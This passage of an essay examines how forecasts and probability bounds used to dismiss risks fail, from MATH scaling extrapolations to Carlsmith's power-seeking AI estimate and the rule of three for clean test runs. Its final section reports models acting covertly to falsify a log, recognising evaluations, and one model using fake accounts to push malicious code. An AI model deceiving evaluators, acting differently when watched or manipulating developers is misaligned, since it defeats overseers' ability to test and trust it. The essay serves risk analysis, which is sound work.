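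The line also extended much too far beyond the data, covering 26 powers of ten when the data covered little more than one. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts can reach by using models trained with less compute to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve school word problems. The forecasts were reliable only if at least one of those models had been trained with at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute.

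### What changed in a year

In June 2022 Google researchers presented Minerva, a family of models made by training its PaLM language models further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported these scores on MATH:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
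|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

In the last column, the model tried each problem many times (64 for the largest model, 256 for the others) and gave its most common answer. The 62-billion-parameter version passed 40%, so the estimate of 10^35 parameters was too high by a factor of more than 10^24. Anyone who had used that estimate to dismiss a threat model that depended on strong mathematical reasoning would have been wrong the following year.

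Even 62 billion parameters was far more than necessary. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the largest GPT-2, scored 84.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. DeepSeek had distilled the model from R1. MATH's problems are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but it also solved 22% of the problems in a harder 2025 competition held after its release.

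The original estimate assumed that models would keep answering without writing out their working. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried having the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write out its solution first, and its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes were causing errors in later steps, and thought that written solutions might help once models became more reliable.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that writing out the steps helped models with about 100 billion parameters but not small ones, whose reasoning was fluent but illogical. The 2021 result was correct for GPT-2 but did not apply to models 100 times larger. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with and without written steps across 14 models and found that the steps raised scores on MATH by as much as 41.6 points.

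Someone could have treated the figure of 100 billion parameters as a bound, and that bound would also have failed. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) studied models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning. One kind of logical deduction appeared between 0.8 and 1.1 billion parameters, and another kind appeared between 1.5 and 1.6 billion.

Written steps explain only part of the improvement. PaLM also wrote out its solutions, but its largest version scored only 8.8%. The mathematical training raised that to 33.6%, and voting raised it to 50.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, after training on their mathematics exercises, did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not seen them.

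The new methods also made increasing model size more effective. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, Minerva's single-attempt accuracy rose about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, compared with 1.3 for GPT-2. By the same straight-line extrapolation, Minerva would need about 2 trillion parameters to reach 40% on a single attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed only that larger models would not be enough "if scaling trends continue", and they called for new algorithms, which were later developed. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the team, recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* that at least one person went further and called the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

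Steinhardt had also organised a forecasting contest in August 2021. The forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but Minerva scored 50.3%, far outside the range they considered likely. A separate team, paid about $2,500, had given only about a one-in-four chance to a score above that level by 2026. Progress on resisting deliberately misleading images, however, was somewhat slower than the contest forecast.

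The best score on MATH had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Barnett's forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a prediction its writer made in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year AI had proved dozens of theorems and the writer thought the prediction had failed, but the case was more ambiguous on inspection. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question in complexity theory open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

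Hendrycks and colleagues made another prediction from trends, and it was correct. They expected HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to be solved within "a few orders of magnitude" if scaling continued. OpenAI's Codex solved about 29% of the problems on the first attempt in 2021, and several models passed 90% in 2024. Those models probably used about a thousand times Codex's training compute, although their developers don't publish the figures.

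The HumanEval forecast extrapolated much less far than the MATH forecast. It was also safer because better methods could only make it come true sooner, while they made the MATH forecast false. A trend in past results shows how much of a resource current methods need, but dismissing a research direction requires knowing the least that any method would need.

### Forecasts of data and computing power

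Two other forecasts used many more measurements. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, estimated what it would take to reach ambitious targets in five areas, including language, speech and images. They relied on a regularity in which error falls as a power of the number of training examples, m:

Error ≈ α m^β

Growth in data needed = (target error ÷ current error)^(1/β)

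For a model that predicts the next word, the current error was 3.37, the target was 2.48, and the slope β was −0.066. On these figures, reaching the target would need about 100 times as much data. The result is again sensitive to the slope: a β of −0.05 would give about 460 times, and −0.08 about 46 times. Across the five areas, the estimates ranged from 33 to 971 times as much data, and from 6.6 to 456 times larger models.

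On one chip similar to Nvidia's V100, a single training pass through the data would take 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for one that predicts individual characters. Hestness and colleagues concluded that reaching the language targets would require significant innovation.

But the available compute was never limited to one chip. The same paper reduced the 84 years to about a week by making the model more efficient and spreading the work over 2,048 chips. The 9,600 years come to about 4×10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could deliver in three and a half months. Nesov's estimate of the compute for a 2026 frontier model is more than 300 times larger. GPT-3 passed the character model's 146 billion parameters in 2020, with 175 billion. The paper also advised chip designers to support recurrent networks better, when Transformers were about to replace them in language work.

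For images, the same method was too optimistic. Hestness and colleagues estimated that a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, would require 81 times as much data and a model 12 times larger. They thought this goal "may not be far out of reach". One pass through that data would take about 10^20 FLOP, so 100 passes would take about 10^22.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, put the same target at 10^28 FLOP, a million times more. They had collected results from 1,058 papers and found that the computing power behind ImageNet models rose with roughly the 14th power of performance. The best model then had an error rate of 11.5% and had used about 10^23 FLOP, already ten times the earlier estimate for reaching 5%. Cutting the error to 5% meant improving by a factor of 2.3:

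2.3^14 ≈ 10^5, so 10^23 × 10^5 = 10^28 FLOP

Thompson and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $100 billion. A different measure of computation gave an exponent of 9, which would require only 1,800 times as much computation. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law but gave 10^36 FLOP, 100 million times the power law's estimate, so the data don't establish a bound. Thompson and colleagues concluded that "along current trends" deep learning could not reach their targets, and that progress was becoming unsustainable. A July 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* kept that conclusion.

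The results since then are mixed. The best published error on ImageNet had fallen only to about 9% by 2022. The 5% target may also have lost its meaning, because researchers found that about 6% of the test labels were wrong. A model that identified every picture correctly could therefore miss the target.

The forecast clearly failed on MS COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures. According to its fitted curve, cutting error from 46.7% to 30% would take a billion times more computation. By 2023 the best systems had reached 34%, which on the same curve should have taken about three million times the computation used to reach 46.7%. That would be over 10^29 FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train any model.

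One of the translation targets was impossible because of the metric it used. Error was defined as 100 minus BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human reference. The best systems scored about 46, and the target was 90. Good human translators would also fall far short of 90, because they choose different words from one another. The calculation put the computing power required at 10^52 FLOP or more, but no amount would have been enough.

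The supply estimate is also out of date. In 2020, 10^28 FLOP seemed prohibitive, but Nesov's figure for a 2026 frontier model is already an eighth of that. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, a 10^28 FLOP training run would arrive in about 2028. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would need more efficient methods, but they also underestimated how much companies would spend.

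### A billion parameters in a childhood

A much older dismissal, from 1963, concerned models of language that predict each word from the few words before it. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a child could not plausibly learn the values of 10^9 parameters in a childhood of 10^8 seconds, or about three years.

Such a number of parameters comes from a table giving the probability of every word after every possible pair of words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the table has 1,000³ = 10^9 entries. A child who had to learn each entry separately would need to learn ten a second without sleeping, and most of the entries would be for combinations the child had never heard.

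This is a good argument against learning language by filling in a table. Its margin is only a factor of ten, but the problem of unheard combinations quickly gets worse as contexts get longer. The argument doesn't show that a system with 10^9 parameters needs 10^9 separate lessons, or that statistical learning in general cannot explain language. Unlike table entries, a neural network's parameters are not independent. One example can adjust all of them, and what the network learns about one word also changes its predictions for similar words.

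Similar arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has argued that people must learn a great deal from each second of experience, because the brain has around 10^14 synapses and a person lives for only a few times 10^9 seconds. The human genome holds only about 6×10^9 bits, so genes can't specify every synapse separately.

Language models settle only part of the dispute. They show that a system can learn fluent grammar by adjusting billions of parameters to predict text, which many followers of Chomsky had thought hopeless. But Miller and Chomsky were writing about people, and a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while a frontier model trains on about 170 trillion tokens. The success of language models is therefore weak evidence that a child could learn the same way.

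### What *Perceptrons* proved

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It had three layers of units, but training adjusted only the last set of connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what such a network could compute.

The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t. To compute XOR it must satisfy four conditions:

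- With both inputs at 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first input at 1, the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second input at 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs at 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. So no choice of weights works, however long the training lasts.

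Minsky and Papert also proved more general results. For example, a perceptron that decides whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd or even needs at least one detector that looks at every dot at once. These lower bounds remain correct, and they apply to networks with one trained layer and detectors that each see a limited part of the input.

An additional unit solves the XOR problem by detecting when both inputs are 1 and subtracting 2 from their sum. The result is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. As Thompson and colleagues point out, Minsky and Papert knew that intermediate units could help. Their theorems ruled out one route but did not cover networks with more layers. They suspected that extending their work to such networks would be "sterile", though they called this an intuitive judgment and said that researchers should test it.

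Most researchers nevertheless left the field. Historians disagree about how much the book was to blame. Thompson and colleagues emphasise that computers of the time were far too slow for the most obvious application, computer vision. Researchers also lacked a widely known method for training the intermediate layers until backpropagation became popular in 1986.

A bound on computing power would have been reasonable in 1969, but only for a while. Processors became about 50,000 times faster over the following decades, and graphics chips had added another factor of 35 by 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The MATH estimate lasted about a year because researchers kept testing new models on the problems. Few people were training multilayer networks in the 1970s, so researchers were much less likely to discover that the pessimism was wrong.

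### Guarantees that large networks lacked

Theory also seemed to give a reason to avoid networks with more parameters than training examples. Such a network could overfit, meaning that it memorises the examples, including their errors, and then does badly on new ones. Statistical learning theory made this worry precise with upper bounds on the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. These bounds loosen as the set of models that training could produce gets more flexible.

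Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little these limits say about large networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, of which 50,000 are for training. One of their networks had 1.65 million parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, the formula that limits how much a 208-bit update can memorise gives

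Gap in accuracy ≤ √((5.3×10^7 × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 100,000) ≈ 19

This limit of 1,900 percentage points is vacuous. The actual gap was about 14 points, since the network got every training picture right and about 86% of new ones.

Their main experiment showed that a better formula of the same kind would not have helped. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a cat might be labeled "truck". The same network still learned all 50,000 labels perfectly, but it got only 9.8% right on new pictures, which is no better than guessing.

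With random labels, the gap was about 90 points. Many classical limits on the gap depend only on the network and the number of examples, not on the labels, so they must allow a gap of about 90 points for the real labels too. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation. Accuracy on new pictures fell only from 89% to 86%, so those techniques were not the main reason the network did well.

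The theorems were correct, but they did not imply that a very flexible network would probably overfit. That belief was a statistical intuition. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires a limited set of models. A network without that guarantee may still do well on the data people actually have.

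Later experiments showed that the intuition could be misleading. As models grow, error on new data first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict. It peaks around the size at which a model can just fit all its training data, and in many cases then falls again, sometimes below its previous minimum. Someone who stopped at the peak would have concluded that larger models perform worse.

Researchers have since found tighter bounds on generalization error by measuring how far they can compress a trained network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first useful bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, the opposite of what one would expect from their parameter counts.

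Those limits treated each document as one example, and they required so much compression that the resulting models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts each token instead. Having more examples greatly reduces the compression needed. In the formula above, a ten-point limit with 50,000 examples requires a model of only about 1,400 bits. If two trillion tokens could count as independent examples, the model could take up about 7 gigabytes. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the paper uses different mathematics, but its method gave meaningful limits for models as large as LLaMA2 with 70 billion parameters.

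Even these limits cover only how well a model predicts text like its training data. They also do not explain why training finds solutions that work on new data when so many others fit the examples equally well. A common answer is that training favours simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that nobody has proved that this kind of simplicity leads to accurate predictions, so this explanation lacks the sort of theorem that supported the older one.

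## Bounds made by multiplying probabilities

Some threat models depend on a series of events that must all happen before any harm occurs, rather than on a countable resource. A common way to estimate such a risk is to assign each step a probability and multiply. Ten steps at 50% each give about one in a thousand, which seems low enough to dismiss the threat.

Bounds of this kind list the steps a pathway requires and estimate how likely each one is to happen. An upper limit on the risk should therefore include only necessary steps and give each a generously high probability. Critics of the method think people tend to include unnecessary steps and set the probabilities too low.

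### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote the best-known calculation of this kind about AI. He meant it as a case for concern, but people can use the same method to dismiss a risk. The report is about AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, with a deadline of 2070:

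1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
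6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

The table multiplies Carlsmith's figures step by step, then does the same with a somewhat higher set chosen for illustration.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Higher set | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
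| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 21% | 60% | 43% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 80% | 35% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 21% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 20% |

No premise's probability rises by more than 20 percentage points, and the last premise's doesn't change, but the result is almost four times as large because the proportional increases multiply: 1.23 × 1.13 × 1.5 × 1.23 × 1.5 ≈ 3.8.

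Carlsmith reported that low estimates for the premises gave an overall probability of about 1% and high ones about 40%, and that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, for example from 65% to 75% or from 40% to 46%, would double the product. Nobody can judge the difficulty of alignment that finely.

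For a dismissal, the relevant result is the high one, and a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2070 rules out nothing.

AI progress since 2021 has made the first premise much more likely, but setting it to 100% raises the product only to 8%. The third and fifth premises lower the product more, and without them it would be 32%. Carlsmith gave the third 40% partly because training against visible power-seeking might work well, and because testers would be looking for systems that only pretended to be safe. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less than the defeat of humanity.

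### Why the product tends to come out too low

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a small number the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall. Trump passed the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

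One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. The 25% is more clearly a mistake, because the probabilities for the last two stages should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four, which would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed. If Silver had used a combined 74% for those two stages and changed nothing else, his original calculation would have given 4.6%, about three times as much.

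Suppose that six steps lead to a disaster and each has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 1.6%. But suppose also that the steps share a cause. There is a 10% chance that companies and governments are careless throughout, which makes every step 90% likely, and otherwise each step has a chance of about 45.6%. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all six is now

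10% × 0.9^6 + 90% × 0.456^6 ≈ 6.1%

Once five steps have happened, the careless world is the more likely one, and the sixth step has about an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who gave it 50% would be ignoring the evidence from the first five. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because they learn less from imagining a surprise than from experiencing one.

People also avoid stating probabilities close to 100%. The markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages implies about 90% for one and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. If people give middling probabilities for every step, the product depends mostly on the number of steps, and a sceptic can always lower it by adding another.

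The alignment researcher Nate Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Soares's quick estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the longer list lowered his answer even though he was on guard against the effect. Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, but this is not an independent check because he had tried to keep his figures consistent.

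A much simpler bound avoids both problems. The chance that every step happens can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, however the steps are related. If someone can show that a single necessary step has at most a 1% chance, the same limit applies to the whole pathway. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, and reached a total of about one in five million. A good argument about alignment might justify the 0.1%, but one in five million is far smaller than the chance that the list of steps is mistaken.

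Thorstad (2026) concentrates on one claim in this way in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The case for worrying about power-seeking AI relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad argues that the case needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If so, the third and fourth premises have less support than they seem to. The strong version may still be true even if nobody has established it, so the objection is a reason to lower the estimate but not an upper bound on it.

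### Other routes to the same outcome

Even if every probability is correct, their product covers only the route that the listed steps describe. Carlsmith points out that his figure is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those in which people use AI to do harm.

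If there were ten independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be 40%.

Soares showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to solve it. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. The figures are only an illustration, but together with Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe they leave more than 70% unaccounted for, because neither list of conditions covers most of what could happen.

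Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't need all three. For instance, it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to any list of steps to catastrophe, since catastrophe might happen without all of them. He thinks his own list holds up well, because nearly every story about power-seeking AI includes most of his premises, and he doubts that other routes make up more than half of the risk. If he is right, the total risk is at most about twice the product of his probabilities.

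Counting routes can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who lists dozens of ways something could happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each can make almost anything look likely.

### Does splitting a question help?

Carlsmith's main defence of the method is that some outcomes do require many things to go a certain way. He gives the example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Someone who estimated the probability of this in one or two broad steps could easily overlook how much it requires. The skill is in finding steps that are separate. If one underlying fact would drive several of them, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, that fact should be its own step.

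Separate figures also make it easier to find out where people disagree. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, estimated Carlsmith's premises and put the overall risk at 1%, against his original 5%. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but were far more confident that the damage would stay limited.

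The panel also provides a rough check on the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying its median answers for all six premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of the overall risk it stated directly. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, using similar steps but assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate was 23.2%. The product was lower than the direct estimate both times, as Yudkowsky would predict, but by a factor of five for the panel and only 1.2 for Bates's respondents. Some of the panel's gap may arise because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Neither comparison shows whether the direct answers were closer to the truth than the products.

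Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that imagining all those earlier successes is hard. The first version of his estimate also had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure, a mistake he later corrected.

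Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies estimate what fraction of people will complete a process, such as a purchase, by multiplying the fractions who get through each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a company can measure each stage on thousands of customers and correct its mistakes within days, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

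Formal research gives the method qualified support. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated unknown quantities. Splitting the question improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on the other six. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors, which compound instead of cancelling. A review of forecasting research is titled *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. Anecdotally, one former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

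The risk of an AI catastrophe is certainly uncertain, so it may be the kind of question where splitting helps.

### Ranges in place of single figures

So far each step has had a single probability. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed how much the result can change when each step has a range instead. The paradox, another of Enrico Fermi's questions, is why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. People usually estimate how many civilisations there should be with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable.

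Sandberg and colleagues begin with a simplified version:

1. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance is one in a billion.
2. The galaxy has 100 billion stars, so about 100 should have intelligent life. The chance that none does is e^-100, or 3.7×10^-44.
3. Now suppose that each factor could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average number of stars with intelligent life is still 100, but the median is only about 9.
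4. Some combinations of low factors make life so rare that the galaxy is probably empty. Averaged over all the combinations, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

The best guesses made an empty galaxy look impossible, although someone with these ranges should think it quite likely. In the full model, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. The main reason is that nobody knows how easily life begins, which the model represents with a spread of 50 powers of ten in each direction.

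They also tried a method that relies less on their own judgment. They picked a published estimate of each factor at random, multiplied the estimates, and repeated this many times. That gave a 30% chance that the expected number was below one.

Bates applied this second method to AI. Each simulation took one person's answer for each step, perhaps a different person's each time, and multiplied the answers. The geometric mean of 5,000 simulations was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% from multiplying the averages. The ordinary mean was still around 15%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, though he still considered 1.6% too high for comfort.

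Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. Mixing different people's answers removes any correlation. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations at 9%, and the mean falls to 25%. If some people are pessimistic about every step because they have a consistent view of how AI will go, mixing their answers with an optimist's produces views that nobody holds.

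### Mean or median

A two-step example shows why the mean and the median can be so far apart. Suppose each step has a probability of either 80% or 2%, we have no idea which, and learning about one step would tell us nothing about the other.

| First step | Second step | Chance of this case | Chance that both steps happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 25% | 64% |
| 80% | 2% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 80% | 25% | 1.6% |
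| 2% | 2% | 25% | 0.04% |

The median and geometric mean of the risk are both 1.6%. The ordinary mean is 16.8%, because the risk is 64% a quarter of the time. These figures are close to Bates's, although his survey had more steps and much more varied answers.

A decision about risk should generally use the mean, because the mean is the probability of disaster given our uncertainty about the steps. In 100 unrelated situations like this one, about 17 would end in disaster, not one or two. An insurer who charged $1.60 for a policy that paid out $100 would lose an average of about $15 per policy.

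Sandberg and colleagues also estimated how likely the galaxy is to be empty by averaging that probability over all the combinations. The mean number of civilisations was misleading because it doesn't measure that probability. For AI we want to know how likely a catastrophe is, so the equivalent figure in Bates's simulations is around 15%, not 1.6%.

The median does reflect the fact that most of the cases are fairly safe. That matters if we can find out which case we are in before we have to act. In the example, learning that the first step is unlikely would lower the estimated risk from 17% to 0.8%, while learning that it is likely would raise it to 33%. Bates recommends that funders put more money into research that could help us find out which case we are in, and the wide spread of his results is a good argument for doing so.

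The median is a poor basis for dismissing a threat model, though, because it can fall almost to zero without making the worst case any less likely. If the low value for each step were 0.0002% instead of 2%, the median risk would fall from 1.6% to 0.00016%, but the mean would still be 16%. To justify a mean below 1%, someone would have to show that the case in which both steps are likely has less than about a one in 64 chance.

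## Bounds from measured ability and from clean test runs

Carlsmith and his critics had to guess their probabilities because nobody has watched an AI go through the steps to a catastrophe. But developers can measure some things directly, by running a model many times and counting how often it does something harmful, or by testing whether it can do the harm at all. One such measurement often replaces separate studies of many threat models. This saves a lot of work, but if the measurement is misleading, every dismissal that relies on it fails.

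### How much a clean test allows

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

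Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that people will use ten million times.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures allowed in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The supply here is the number of failures the model could produce in use, and the requirement is the number that would cause the harm. If the harm is an occasional rude answer, 1,000 clean runs may be enough. If a single failure would cause the harm, as when a model steals its own weights, the developer needs three times as many clean tests as uses to bound the expected number of failures at one, and 300 times as many tests as uses to bound it at 0.01.

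The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But suppose we start with no idea of the rate and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). A thousand clean runs give about an even chance of another thousand, and a 0.01% chance of another ten million. Most people would start out more optimistic, often for good reasons, but then most of their confidence about the ten million uses comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

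Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion clean flights, which is 3.4 million years of testing on one computer or 3,400 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish reliability at this level. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs also need too much testing.

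They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 flights, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and checking that joint failures are that rare takes as much testing as checking one extremely reliable program. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

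Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Each test can also give researchers more than a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. Even a tiny probability can be measured, since a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The highest probability in a set of queries rises with the size of the set, regularly enough to extrapolate to larger sets.

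Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10^-12 chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10^-9 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.8 at a million queries, so the most dangerous of them has about a 1 in 6,000 chance. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour. The paper found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested.

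### When tests differ from use

Both methods assume that the tests resemble real use, and this assumption usually fails first. Even small differences between the two can greatly change the results. In a test described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, pressured the model to falsify a log. The model acted covertly in 3.4% of runs when its goal was mildly worded and in 20.7% when the instructions called the goal its only measure of success. Testing only the mild wording, even a million times, could therefore underestimate the rate under the stronger wording by a factor of six.

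One remedy is to test on real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took a broad sample of users' recent conversations with GPT-5.4, had the new model write the last reply in each, and checked the results. OpenAI acknowledges that usage changes over time. The earlier replies in those conversations also came from the old model, so the method shows little about how they would have gone with the new one. Some users also search for failures on purpose. Developers can search too, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that they may find failures too rare to ever come up in use, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

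A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5 sometimes recognised tests, and once correctly named the METR task it was working on. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have known they were being tested. In the second case, more clean runs of the same kind would add no evidence about how the models behave outside tests.

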